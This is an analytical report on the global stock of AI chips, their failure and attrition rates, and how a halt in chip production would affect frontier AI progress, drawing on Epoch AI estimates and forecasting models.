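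units sold of a model = (revenue from computing products × the model's share) / average price

Epoch AI takes the revenue shares mainly from Nvidia's comments on its earnings, and the prices from press and analyst reports. Between February 2024 and January 2025, for example, Nvidia's computing products brought in $102.3 billion. About 80% of that came from the H100 and H200, at an average price of about $28,000, which implies about 2.9 million chips. After also removing software and cloud revenue and converting the figures to calendar quarters, Epoch AI gets 2.7 million for 2024.

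Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and 3 million Blackwells, not counting sales to China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Using Huang's numbers instead would raise the worldwide total at the end of 2025 by only about 5%.

The other makers' numbers are less certain. Google does not publish how many TPUs it has, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom, which supplies them, and divides by an estimated price per chip. Epoch AI is least confident in its figures for Amazon's chips. For most of its 90% ranges, the high end is roughly twice the low end.

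To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts each to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. A B200 counts as about 2.5 and an A100 as about 0.3. The total excludes Nvidia's sales before 2022, but Epoch AI separately estimates that all the A100s and V100s in service at the end of 2021 amounted to about 330,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2% of the total four years later.

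### Size and growth

The total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents dates from January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and is already well out of date. The quarterly sales that Epoch AI published later that month add up to 18.1 million, even with incomplete data for the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated a total of roughly 20 million by the end of 2025.

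The total for 2026 has to be estimated from growth rates. The quarterly sales add up to 12.6 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that total computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, which would make about 33 million by mid-2026. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) implies a higher total of about 44 million, since it puts the capacity of the 60 or so largest AI data centers at 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. That total is rough because the 12 million includes sites still under construction. If growth has continued at 2.6 times a year, the stock at the end of 2026 is around 50 million.

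The estimated growth rate depends on the period measured. Epoch AI's fit to quarterly sales since 2022 gives growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. That period includes a surge in 2023, when additions grew roughly sixfold. Since 2024, additions have grown about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI. It sees some signs of a further slowdown but says they are not statistically significant. The calculations below use 2.5.

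### The age of the stock

At the end of 2025, Blackwell was already the largest generation, although Nvidia had been shipping it for only about a year. These shares come from adding up Epoch AI's quarterly sales:

| Chips | Share of computing power sold from 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 35% |
| Nvidia Hopper, including versions for China | 26% |
| Google TPUs | 17% |
| Amazon | 10% |
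| AMD | 6% |
| Huawei | 4% |
| Nvidia A100, including a version for China | 2% |

Chips sold in 2025 provided 62% of the computing power, those sold in 2024 provided 29%, and those sold earlier provided 9%. The average age, weighted by computing power, was about one year.

The stock stays this young as long as sales keep growing. If sales grow by a factor g every year, the average age of everything sold settles at

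average age = 1 / ln(g)

and the share older than a years is g^(−a). With g = 2.5, the average age is 1.1 years and only about 6% of the computing power is more than three years old.

Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, had no recorded sales by July 2026, so Blackwell's share has probably grown since 2025. This adds to the risk from a shared defect like the one in Titan's resistors. A fault that disabled half of all Blackwells would have removed about 18% of the world's AI computing power even at the end of 2025.

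### Epoch AI's allowance for failures

Epoch AI's worldwide total counts chips delivered and does not subtract those since retired. Epoch AI argues that retirements are small compared with growth, and its sales data support this. Even if every chip sold before 2024 had disappeared by the end of 2025, the total would have been only 9% lower.

Epoch AI's earlier study of Nvidia chips alone, however, did subtract failed chips. No one had counted them, so Epoch AI estimated their number from an assumed chip lifespan.

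In the model, chip lifespans follow a normal distribution with an average of 5 years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years, so about two-thirds of chips last between 3.5 and 6.5 years. Epoch AI also tested averages of 3 and 9 years. The estimate of working computing power is about 4 × 10^21 operations a second with an average of 5 or 9 years, and about 3 × 10^21 with an average of 3 years. Almost no chips would have failed yet with a 9-year average, so the 3-year estimate implies that failures had removed roughly a quarter of the computing power sold.

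The 3- and 9-year averages come from two records that are poor guides to how long an AI chip lasts. A 2017 analysis of Titan found an average of 2.9 years between failures for each GPU, which reflects the defective resistors. In Meta's Llama run, 268 GPU-related interruptions work out to one per GPU every nine years, but most of those GPUs probably returned to service. Epoch AI acknowledges that the failures did not necessarily destroy the chips and treats both numbers as lower bounds. Its 5-year average is roughly the geometric mean of these two lower bounds.

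The assumption that chip lifetimes follow a normal curve is also questionable. At a constant failure rate of 11% a year, a chip averages nine years between failures, but failures begin on the first day. Under a normal curve with a 9-year average, almost no chips fail in the first four years, and then most fail within a few years of each other. A rate measured over 54 days cannot show whether failures follow that pattern.

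None of this mattered for Epoch AI's purpose, which was to measure growth. All three lifespans gave the same growth rate, 2.3 times a year. After a halt, the same three assumptions would lead to completely different outcomes. This table applies them to chips that are 1.5 years old when supply stops:

| Average lifespan assumed | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years | Left after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
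| 3 years | 19% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 years | 64% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 9 years | Almost 100% | 95% | 37% |

We can therefore learn very little from past sales about how long chips last, because while the stock is growing quickly, old chips make up too little of it for their failures to be noticeable.

Supercomputer records are more informative, and they suggest that chips last longer than 5 years on average. If the average were 5 years, about 9% of chips would fail by age three. That would be about 40 of the 448 A100s at Delta, but staff there replaced four. About three-quarters would fail by age six, but Summit apparently ran for six years on its original V100s. Chips may fail more often in clusters that are hotter and busier than Delta, but the difference between 40 and four is large.

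### Projections with a constant loss rate

The simplest projection applies the constant-hazard formula to the whole stock. The loss rate counts only chips that owners cannot repair.

| Permanent loss per year | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years | Left after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 95% | 92% |
| 3% | 91% | 86% | 78% |
| 9% | 75% | 62% | 47% |

The 1% row is close to Delta's H100 replacement rate and above its A100 rate. The 3% row is about the highest rate consistent with Delta's two H100 replacements and leaves some room for clusters that run hotter. The 9% row is the pessimistic case derived from Meta's Llama run.

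A stock of 50 million H100-equivalents losing 3% a year would still have about 43 million after five years. To use nearly all of them in large jobs, owners would have to swap chips between servers, as described earlier.

It is reasonable to assume a constant rate for about as long as the records cover, which is roughly three years for A100s and much less for H100s. The eight-year column goes far beyond that.

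### Adding wear-out

Engineers often describe wear-out with a Weibull curve, a formula for survival in which the hazard rate can rise with age. The following version is only an illustration, because no one has enough data on old AI chips to fit such a curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/8)³)

Here t is the chip's age in years, and 8 is the characteristic life, the age by which about 63% of chips have failed. The exponent of 3 makes the hazard rate rise with the square of age, from about 1.3% a year at age 1.5 to 15% at age five and 38% at age eight. Half of the chips would fail by about age seven.

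Chips that are already in service when the halt begins have survived their first months or years, so the projection has to start from there. For a chip that is 1.5 years old, the chance of lasting t more years is

S(1.5 + t) / S(1.5)

A chip that is 1.5 years old has an 84% chance of lasting three more years, because S(4.5) / S(1.5) = 0.837 / 0.993. The chance is 59% for five more years and 19% for eight.

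Assuming every chip is 1.5 years old is a little pessimistic, since the average age weighted by computing power is about one year. With the mix of ages that a growth rate of 2.5 produces, the shares left would be about 87%, 65% and 25%. Wear would remove the oldest chips first, which provide little of the computing power.

The curve may also overstate failures among chips that run cool. It predicts that about 5% of chips fail by age three, which would have been 23 of Delta's A100s, but staff replaced four. It could understate failures among hot, busy chips, for which there is no comparable record.

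### Which assumption matters most

The Weibull curve above covers only wear-out, but chips would also fail at random. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the share of chips that survives both is the product of the two survival shares. The next table shows the share left after five years for different rates of random loss and different characteristic lives, again for chips that start at 1.5 years old.

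| Characteristic life | 1% random loss a year | 3% random loss a year | 9% random loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 11% | 10% | 7% |
| 8 years | 56% | 51% | 37% |
| 12 years | 81% | 73% | 53% |
| No wear-out | 95% | 86% | 62% |

Raising the random loss rate from 1% to 3% lowers the surviving share of chips by one to nine percentage points. At a 1% loss rate, shortening the characteristic life from 8 years to 5 lowers that share by 45 points, and lengthening the life to 12 years raises the share by 25. Of the random loss rates, only 9%, which is probably much too high, has an effect of similar size.

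The random rate matters more over a shorter halt. With a characteristic life of 8 years, raising random losses from 1% to 9% would lower the share left after three years from 82% to 63%, whereas extending the characteristic life to 12 years would raise it from 82% to 92%. Better records of early failures would therefore most improve estimates for a halt of two or three years. For a halt of five years or more, the most useful evidence would come from chips that have been used heavily for at least five years, and almost none of that evidence is public.

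Owners have some influence over the characteristic life, the more important number. In the earlier derating example, running a chip at 15% less power slowed heat-driven wear by a factor of about 1.5 and reduced performance by about 3%. If heat caused most of the wear, that would lengthen a characteristic life of 8 years to 12, and the share left after five years in the 1% column would rise from 56% to 81%. The benefit would be far smaller if chips mostly failed from random faults or a shared defect.

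### Chips not yet in service

The number of running chips would keep growing at first after production stopped, because delivered chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, which corresponds to about 16 million in operation if the lag is one quarter. Epoch AI acknowledges that this lag is a guess.

The share of delivered chips that are still waiting depends on the growth rate and the lag. If sales grow by a factor g a year and chips wait L years before they start work, the share waiting is

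1 − g^(−L)

With g = 2.5 and a three-month lag, the share of chips not yet in use is 20%, which agrees with Epoch AI's figures. With a six-month lag, it is 37%. Reports of Nvidia racks arriving at sites without electricity suggest that the wait has lengthened for some buyers.

The projections above count chips as installed from the day they are delivered, so they already include this group. In practice, operating computing capacity would keep rising after the halt. With a three-month lag between delivery and operation, it would rise by about a quarter before it began to fall. The lag might be longer if chips are waiting for power, but construction crews and utilities would have time to catch up once deliveries stopped.

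Chips still in production when the halt begins would add to the stock. If they amount to three months of future deliveries and the stock has been growing 2.5-fold a year, they would add about 26%. For scale, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, almost as much as the total that Epoch AI had counted for Google in all of 2025.

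If factories could finish and ship those chips, the stock would take about 7.5 years to fall back to its size on the day of the halt with losses of 3% a year, and about 2.4 years with losses of 9%. Whether they could do so depends on the cause of the halt. An agreement could let factories finish the wafers in progress or require them to destroy those wafers. A war that damaged TSMC's plants would probably destroy much of the unfinished work, and undamaged chips might be stuck in Taiwan. The main case leaves these chips out, so it understates the stock after a halt in which factories could finish and ship them.

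### Attrition compared with lost growth

Even if no chips failed, a halt would quickly leave the stock far below the level it would otherwise have reached. Without a halt, a stock growing 2.5-fold a year would reach 6.25 times its starting size in two years. With a halt and a loss rate of 3% a year, it would instead shrink by about 6%. It would then be 6.6 times smaller than without the halt, compared with 6.25 times smaller if every chip survived.

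In general, the gap after t years is

(g / (1 − f))^t

where f is the annual loss rate. For attrition to contribute as much to the gap as lost growth does, 1 − f would have to equal 1/g. At a growth rate of 2.5, that means losing 60% of the chips every year. Growth may well slow down for other reasons, such as shortages of power or money. But if it fell to 1.5 times a year, annual losses would still have to reach 33% to matter as much, which is far above any rate in the records of AI clusters.

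The estimates can also be compared by how many years of growth the losses would undo. If the stock has shrunk to a share S of its size at the halt, it is as large as it was ln(1/S) / ln(g) years before the halt, where g is the factor by which it had been growing each year. Five years of losses at 3% would return the stock to its size about two months before the halt, and five years at 9% to its size about six months before. The Weibull illustration, which leaves 59% of 1.5-year-old chips, would take it back about seven months. Even Epoch AI's 5-year average lifespan, which leaves only 16%, would take it back two years.

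These comparisons use raw arithmetic speed. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year when computing capacity grew 2.6 times, because newer chips also have more memory and faster links. A halt would stop those improvements too, so the lost growth in capacity to run agents would be even larger compared with attrition.

If a country or company could not buy chips while others could, it would still lose only a few percent of its stock a year to attrition. But its share of the world's computing power would fall by 60% or more each year as everyone else's stock grew.

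### The draft treaty's claim about chip life

Like the treaty proposal mentioned at the start, the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats AI chips as short-lived. It would allow member states to sell each other AI chips by default, but it would be stricter about the machines that make chips. One reason, according to the notes on the If Anyone Builds It website, is that the lifecycle of AI chips "is typically only a few years", so chip sales have a relatively short-term effect on a country's capacity to develop AI.

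The claim is probably wrong if it refers to how long chips physically last. Even if 9% of chips were lost each year, half would last more than seven years. Amazon had not retired any working A100 servers when the oldest were nearly six years old, and Microsoft offered V100s until about eight years after their launch. The claim would hold only if chips wore out much earlier than these cases suggest, for example after an average of three years.

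Chip designs leave frontier training after a median of 3.9 years, and many companies write off their chips over five or six years. Both periods are short because better chips keep arriving. If the worldwide stock kept growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, today's chips would make up only about 3% of it in four years.

The draft's argument therefore works best if AI chip production keeps growing, and less well in the situations the treaty has to plan for. Suppose a country joins, buys 5 million H100-equivalents and then withdraws, and the other members stop selling it chips. At a loss rate of 3% a year, it would still have about 4.3 million after five years. If the treaty had also slowed chip production everywhere else, those chips would remain a large part of the world's total.

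The stricter rule for chipmaking equipment still makes sense, because a factory can produce new chips every year, while a stock of purchased chips only shrinks. But the default approval for chip sales rests partly on the idea that the effects of those sales would soon fade, and to support this the draft would need evidence that chips wear out within a few years.

The same problem affects the draft's fallback plan, which is to ban all production of new AI chips if monitoring fails. By far the larger effect of such a ban would be to stop growth at once. It would not empty existing data centers within a few years. Governments that wanted less computing power than the world already had would need to monitor the installed chips, switch them off or destroy them.

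## How long frontier progress could continue on existing chips

Even a shrinking stock of chips could train very large models for years. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 35% of peak speed performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second. For a training run of 10^26 operations, the cluster would need

10^26 / (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million seconds ≈ 33 days

Epoch AI counted 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. If half of them failed, the rest would be enough for 75 clusters of 100,000. About 50 million probably exist now, and half of those would be enough for 250 such clusters.

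This assumes that owners could gather the chips and link them with fast networks. Concentrated ownership would help. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Location is a bigger problem, because chips in different cities cannot easily work in sync. But the 60 or so largest data centers, including unfinished ones, average about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Many could host a cluster of 100,000 without moving any chips, although some would have to mix chip generations in one training run.

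Companies could therefore keep training large models after a halt in chip supply. It is less clear whether the new models would keep improving, and that depends on how much computing goes to research.

### How much computing the frontier labs use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference. The last column compares each estimate with the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running at the time.

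| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Share of running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The five labs together used about 6.1 million chips, or 38% of those running. If installation takes six months instead of three, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only about 12 million chips were running, which would put the labs' share closer to half. The rest of the world's chips probably served smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and systems that recommend posts and advertisements.

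The OpenAI estimate is the firmest, because the company published the power capacity of its data centers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives nearly the same figure, 1.64 million. The Anthropic estimate is based mainly on a memo in which OpenAI described Anthropic's capacity to investors. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how the parent company divides its chips between the AI lab and everything else.

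OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025, which left roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents for research. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than the final training runs that produced its models. Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other labs.

A final training run can use a very small share of total compute. A run that occupies 100,000 chips for 33 days uses about 9,000 chip-years, which is 1% of what 900,000 chips can do in a year.

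### What reallocation could yield

After a halt, labs could get more research computing only by taking chips from other uses. If all five labs divide their computing as OpenAI does, research occupies about 3 million of the 16 million running chips. The table shows how much research computing different shifts would add, and how long the same gain would take if research computing tripled every year.

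| Shift | Research computing | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Labs move a quarter of their inference chips to research | 1.25 times | 2 months |
| Labs stop serving users | 2 times | 8 months |
| Labs take over every running chip in the world | 5 times | 18 months |

Even the most extreme reallocation would replace only a year and a half of growth, and it could happen only once. A single lab could gain more by outbidding its rivals, but they would lose as much as it gained.

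The less extreme shifts are feasible. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent SpaceXAI's entire Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. But labs pay for their chips by serving users. Meta would also be reluctant to give up its recommendation systems, which support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year.

Google and Meta own most of the chips they use, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. As rental contracts expired during a halt, the chips' owners could keep them for their own use or raise the price, so a long halt would probably favor companies that own hardware.

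A later halt would leave a smaller share of chips to reallocate to frontier developers, because they would probably already hold more. Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple their computing power in 2026 while the world's total tripled. In its illustration, two companies that together start with 20% of the world's chips and keep growing at those rates have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five.

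### What a halt freezes and what it slows

A new model's capability depends partly on how many operations its training run uses and partly on how efficiently the training algorithms use them. Researchers often multiply the two to get effective compute. An algorithm that reaches the same capability with a third of the operations triples the effective compute of a run of a given size. Researchers also need computing to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Training data matters too, but a chip shortage would directly limit it only where developers use AI models to write it.

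*From AGI to ASI (2026)* breaks the yearly growth of effective compute into factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more spending on hardware and 3 for better algorithms, which multiply to 11.25. A halt would remove the hardware and spending factors. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still triple every year. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, progress would continue at 45% of its former speed (ln 3 / ln 11.25).

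The share of growth in effective compute that comes from algorithms is uncertain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while algorithmic efficiency has improved two- to sixfold a year. These rates imply that algorithms account for 30% to 53% of the growth.

Training runs could keep growing for a while after a halt. OpenAI's 900,000 research chips could perform about 10^28 operations in a year at 35% of peak speed, a hundred times as many as the 10^26-operation run described above. If runs grew fivefold a year, they would take almost three years to reach that size. But a 10^28-operation run would occupy every research chip for a year, leaving none for experiments, so a company would have to stop enlarging its runs well before then. The computing available for experiments would stop growing on the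 day of the halt, except for any that labs could reallocate from other uses.

### How much of the gain comes from algorithms

In December 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that month that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). McCandlish added that progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

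The statement does not rule out some much larger models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an online post, notes that the figure includes the training that follows pretraining, so Anthropic is not leaving out a large second stage. But Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that the statement covers only "most" models, so the very largest could have used more.

If Anthropic is typical, the size of training runs does not currently limit frontier models, and a halt in chip supply would leave plenty of computing capacity to train more of them. But algorithms might not keep improving as before. Anthropic found its better algorithms while its computing capacity was growing several-fold a year, and Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

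An outside estimate supports the claim that algorithms matter about as much as scale or more. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then fitted the formula

capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

The constant k measures how much a larger run helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in a family differ in size but use much the same training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the operations needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

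e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

every year. Frontier capability as a whole rose by 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better algorithms thus supplied about 54% of the gain. The remaining 0.25 units imply training runs that grow about 4.5-fold a year, which fits the other estimates.

The range is very wide, however. Efficiency improves fourfold a year with k from the Llama 2 family and twentyfold with k from Llama 3.1. With all uncertainty included, Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 times a year, and a yearly gain of 0.1 to 0.5 units at fixed training computing. More importantly for a cut-off, they hold only the size of the training run fixed. Experiment computing grew quickly in the years they studied, so 0.3 units a year is closer to an upper estimate of what a frozen stock could deliver than to a forecast.

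### Algorithmic progress with a fixed number of chips

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a standard model from the economics of innovation to connect algorithms to experiments:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the computing used for experiments, and c is a constant. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If the growth of computing halves, so does the growth of the time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes people, that AI can complete half the time. With human researchers added to the model, the drop is about 45% instead of 50%. Since the formula is linear, a complete stop in computing growth would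 eventually remove about 90% of the time horizon's growth and leave only what comes from hiring more researchers.

The word "eventually" is important here. If E stays constant and nobody adds researchers, the equation gives a growth rate t years after the halt of

g₀ / (1 + β × g₀ × t)

where g₀ is the growth rate on the day of the halt. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year, so g₀ = ln 3.5 ≈ 1.25. They do not estimate β separately. If it equals 1, which means that each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the one before, growth falls to 44% of its old rate after one year and 14% after five. Efficiency would improve about sevenfold over the five years, instead of more than 500-fold.

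This model of a halt is pessimistic, and its main assumption, that computing power for experiments is the main limit on algorithmic research, remains untested. Whitfill and colleagues found that the time horizon rises roughly steadily with training operations within two families of models, but this doesn't test the assumption. They chose it partly because it simplifies the mathematics, and they acknowledge that it rules out rapid progress driven by software alone.

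Some algorithms also help mainly in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which one technique improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10^20 operations but fourfold in a run of 10^25. If runs stopped growing, developers would miss the gains that appear at larger scales. Davidson thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and run sizes change little in that time. This argument applies less well to Ho and colleagues' estimate, which compares models from different years and assumes that algorithms improve equally fast at every scale.

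Even slow algorithmic progress would let the remaining chips do more. If the operations needed for a given capability kept falling sixfold a year, matching a model that now takes 100,000 chips 33 days to train would take about 460 chips the same time three years later. If the pace slowed to twofold a year, it would take 12,500. *The Closing Window (2026)* cites estimates of this progress from threefold to sixtyfold a year and warns that dangerous models could eventually be within reach of small clusters that no government monitors. A halt in chip supply would slow the frontier, but more owners could still catch up with today's models, and losing a few percent of chips a year would hardly hinder them.

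### A halt in the AI Futures Model

The most detailed estimate of how a halt would affect frontier progress comes from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model (2025)* describes the model's predecessors, which calculated software progress from automated labor and the computing power used for experiments, then multiplied it by the computing power used for training. The model forecasts milestones such as the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

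In 2026, one of the model's developers ran it with different dates for stopping growth in both training and experiment computing. The runs used the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than the best human experts.

| Growth in computing stops | Automated Coder arrives | Time from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
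| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

A halt in 2027 delays the milestone by about nine years, but a halt in 2029 delays it by only about one, because labs would have had two more years of growth and the milestone would be only about 14 months away. In either case, the halt prevents future growth but doesn't remove existing chips.

The developer also rebuilt the 2027 result with simple arithmetic, which shows what it depends on:

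1. Experiment computing now grows about threefold a year and the number of human researchers and engineers about twofold. If AI does not transform research first, these rates slow to about 2 and 1.5 by 2030.
2. Ten times more experiment computing makes research 2.5 times as productive. Productivity therefore grows with computing to the power log₁₀(2.5) ≈ 0.4.
3. A hundred times more coding labor makes research twice as productive. Allowing for more researchers as well raises this to three times, an exponent of about 0.24.
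4. Growth in computing therefore raises research effort by a factor of 1.3 to 1.55 a year, and growth in labor by 1.1 to 1.2.
5. Taking 1.4 and 1.15 as typical, computing supplies ln 1.4 / (ln 1.4 + ln 1.15) ≈ 70% of the growth in research effort. A halt leaves the other 30%.
6. Software progress does not fall to 30% of its normal speed at once, because labs would not immediately miss experiments that they had never had the chips to run. Averaged over about 12 years, it runs at roughly half speed.
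7. Training computing, which supplies about half of all progress, stops growing entirely. Half of the progress at half speed is a quarter of the normal rate, so three years of progress takes twelve.

The average in the sixth step came from reading a rough curve, and the calculation leaves out AI that automates research. The developer thought the omitted effects roughly canceled out. Automation would make labor more plentiful, which would soften the slowdown, but it would also worsen labs' shortage of chips for experiments. In the full model, more coding labor can raise research effort at most 15-fold.

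The exponent in the second step matters most, and it rests on interviews and surveys in which researchers estimated how much more they would achieve with more computing. Nobody has tested this on a whole lab. The figure for coding labor is also an estimate, which the developer raised from two to three by judgment. The growth rates up to 2030 are forecasts.

The starting date is just as uncertain. Three months after publishing the model, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If that is right, a halt at the start of 2027 would come about 18 months before the milestone, much like the 2029 halt in the table. Stretching those 18 months by the same proportion would put the Automated Coder in late 2029, a delay of a little over one year instead of nine years. Such a model is therefore much more useful for finding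 out which assumptions a delay depends on than for predicting its length.

### Adding attrition

The AI Futures run holds the number of chips constant, but after a real halt the number would fall. The exponent used in that run allows a rough estimate of the effect. If ten times more experiment computing makes research 2.5 times as productive, ten times less should make it 2.5 times less productive. So if the chip stock shrinks to a share S of its original size, research effort falls to S^0.4 of its original level. The table applies this formula to the survival projections in the previous section. The wear-out row uses the illustrative curve with a characteristic life of 8 years.

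| Losses | After 3 years: chips, research effort | After 5 years | After 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 91%, 96% | 86%, 94% | 69%, 86% |
| 9% a year | 75%, 89% | 62%, 83% | 32%, 64% |
| Wear-out | 84%, 93% | 59%, 81% | 1%, 15% |

Modest chip losses would make little difference to frontier progress for years. Losing 3% of chips a year would lower research effort by about 1.2% annually, while labor growth would raise it by 10–20%. Losing 9% a year would lower it by less than 4% annually. A lab that used half its chips to serve users could offset five years of 9% losses by moving those chips to experiments, since doubling experiment computing would raise research effort by about a third.

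Attrition would affect the final training runs even less. In Ho and colleagues' formula, cutting a run by 14% lowers capability by 0.168 × ln(1/0.86) ≈ 0.025 units, or 17 days of progress at the pre-halt rate. Halving the run sets progress back by about 11 weeks, and in both cases the loss occurs only once.

After 12 years, wear-out could matter more than anything else in the calculation. In the AI Futures run, the Automated Coder arrives in 2039, and almost no chips would be left by then if they followed the illustrative wear-out curve. Nobody has measured the exponent for such large losses either, so the 15% indicates only that research would largely have stopped. A forecast of slow progress over more than a decade therefore implicitly depends on chips lasting much longer than 8 years or on someone resuming production.

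### Other guesses at the delay

One participant in the online discussion where the developer posted these results had guessed beforehand that progress would continue at about a quarter of its speed, and the model's estimate matched. The guess assumed that at least half of algorithmic progress depends on growing hardware. The quarter figure also requires growing computing to supply about half of all progress directly, as in step 7 above. Because the guess and the model share this structure, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

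Another participant expected a halt to stretch the time to superhuman AI by a factor of only 1.3 to 3. On the model's original schedule, with three years to go, the delay would be one to six years. This estimate assumes that the world already has enough chips for AI far beyond human ability, though perhaps with odd gaps, and lacks only better algorithms. The weak point is the assumption that enough chips to run such an AI are also enough to discover it. Someone replied that fitting a known recipe into one data center is much easier than finding the recipe there. The same person believed that current models lack some part of intelligence and that only greater size compensates for it, in which case a halt would cause a much longer delay.

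The undated forum post *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?* gives a shorter estimate. It suggests that cutting production by 95% for a few years might buy "a few months or a year", but offers no calculation. It also notes that the effect would be small if labs spent little on hardware compared with researchers. Recent spending makes that condition implausible, since OpenAI's cloud bill was about $16 billion in 2025 and about half of that went to research computing.

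Most of the disagreement is about whether better algorithms need more chips. The lowest estimates are based on the assumption that algorithmic research is nearly independent of computing, while Whitfill and colleagues treat it as entirely dependent.

### AI systems as researchers

All of these estimates change if AI does much of the research. More efficient models would let the same chips run more AI researchers, so research labor could keep growing after new chip supply stopped.

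Whitfill and colleagues' equation can show when this would be enough to sustain progress. In the version with researchers, labor and experiment computing combine with weights α and 1 − α. Suppose that computing is fixed and that AI labor grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

A^(αλ − β)

Progress speeds up if α × (λ/β) is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less. With the values that Whitfill and colleagues cite, α ≈ 0.67 and λ/β ≈ 0.95, the product is 0.64, so progress would slow down, but much more gradually than without AI researchers. In the earlier example with β = 1, efficiency would improve about 26-fold over five years instead of sevenfold. The product could be higher if AI researchers also became more skilled, because the formula includes only their number.

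The main disagreement is over how much weight to give labor. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. By that formula, a hundred times more labor on the same chips would make progress almost 13 times as fast. In the AI Futures developer's arithmetic, the same increase in labor makes research only two to three times as productive. The exponents on chips are similar, at 0.45 and 0.4, so modest attrition matters little in both approaches. They differ by a factor of four or more on how far AI researchers could make up for missing chips.

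The best evidence comes from Anthropic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the research group METR. Tadepalli says METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. He argues that when researchers become more productive, their company also gives them more chips to test their ideas, and that counting this extra computing reduces AI's share to less than half. If he is right, a halt in new chip supply would have removed a large part of the acceleration.

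Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the possibility of compounding more seriously. If each speed-up helps to produce the next, extending the trend implies superintelligence within a year. On that timetable a halt would matter little, since computing capacity would hardly have time to fall behind. But the trend she extends comes from a period when new chips were still arriving, and it might not continue without them.

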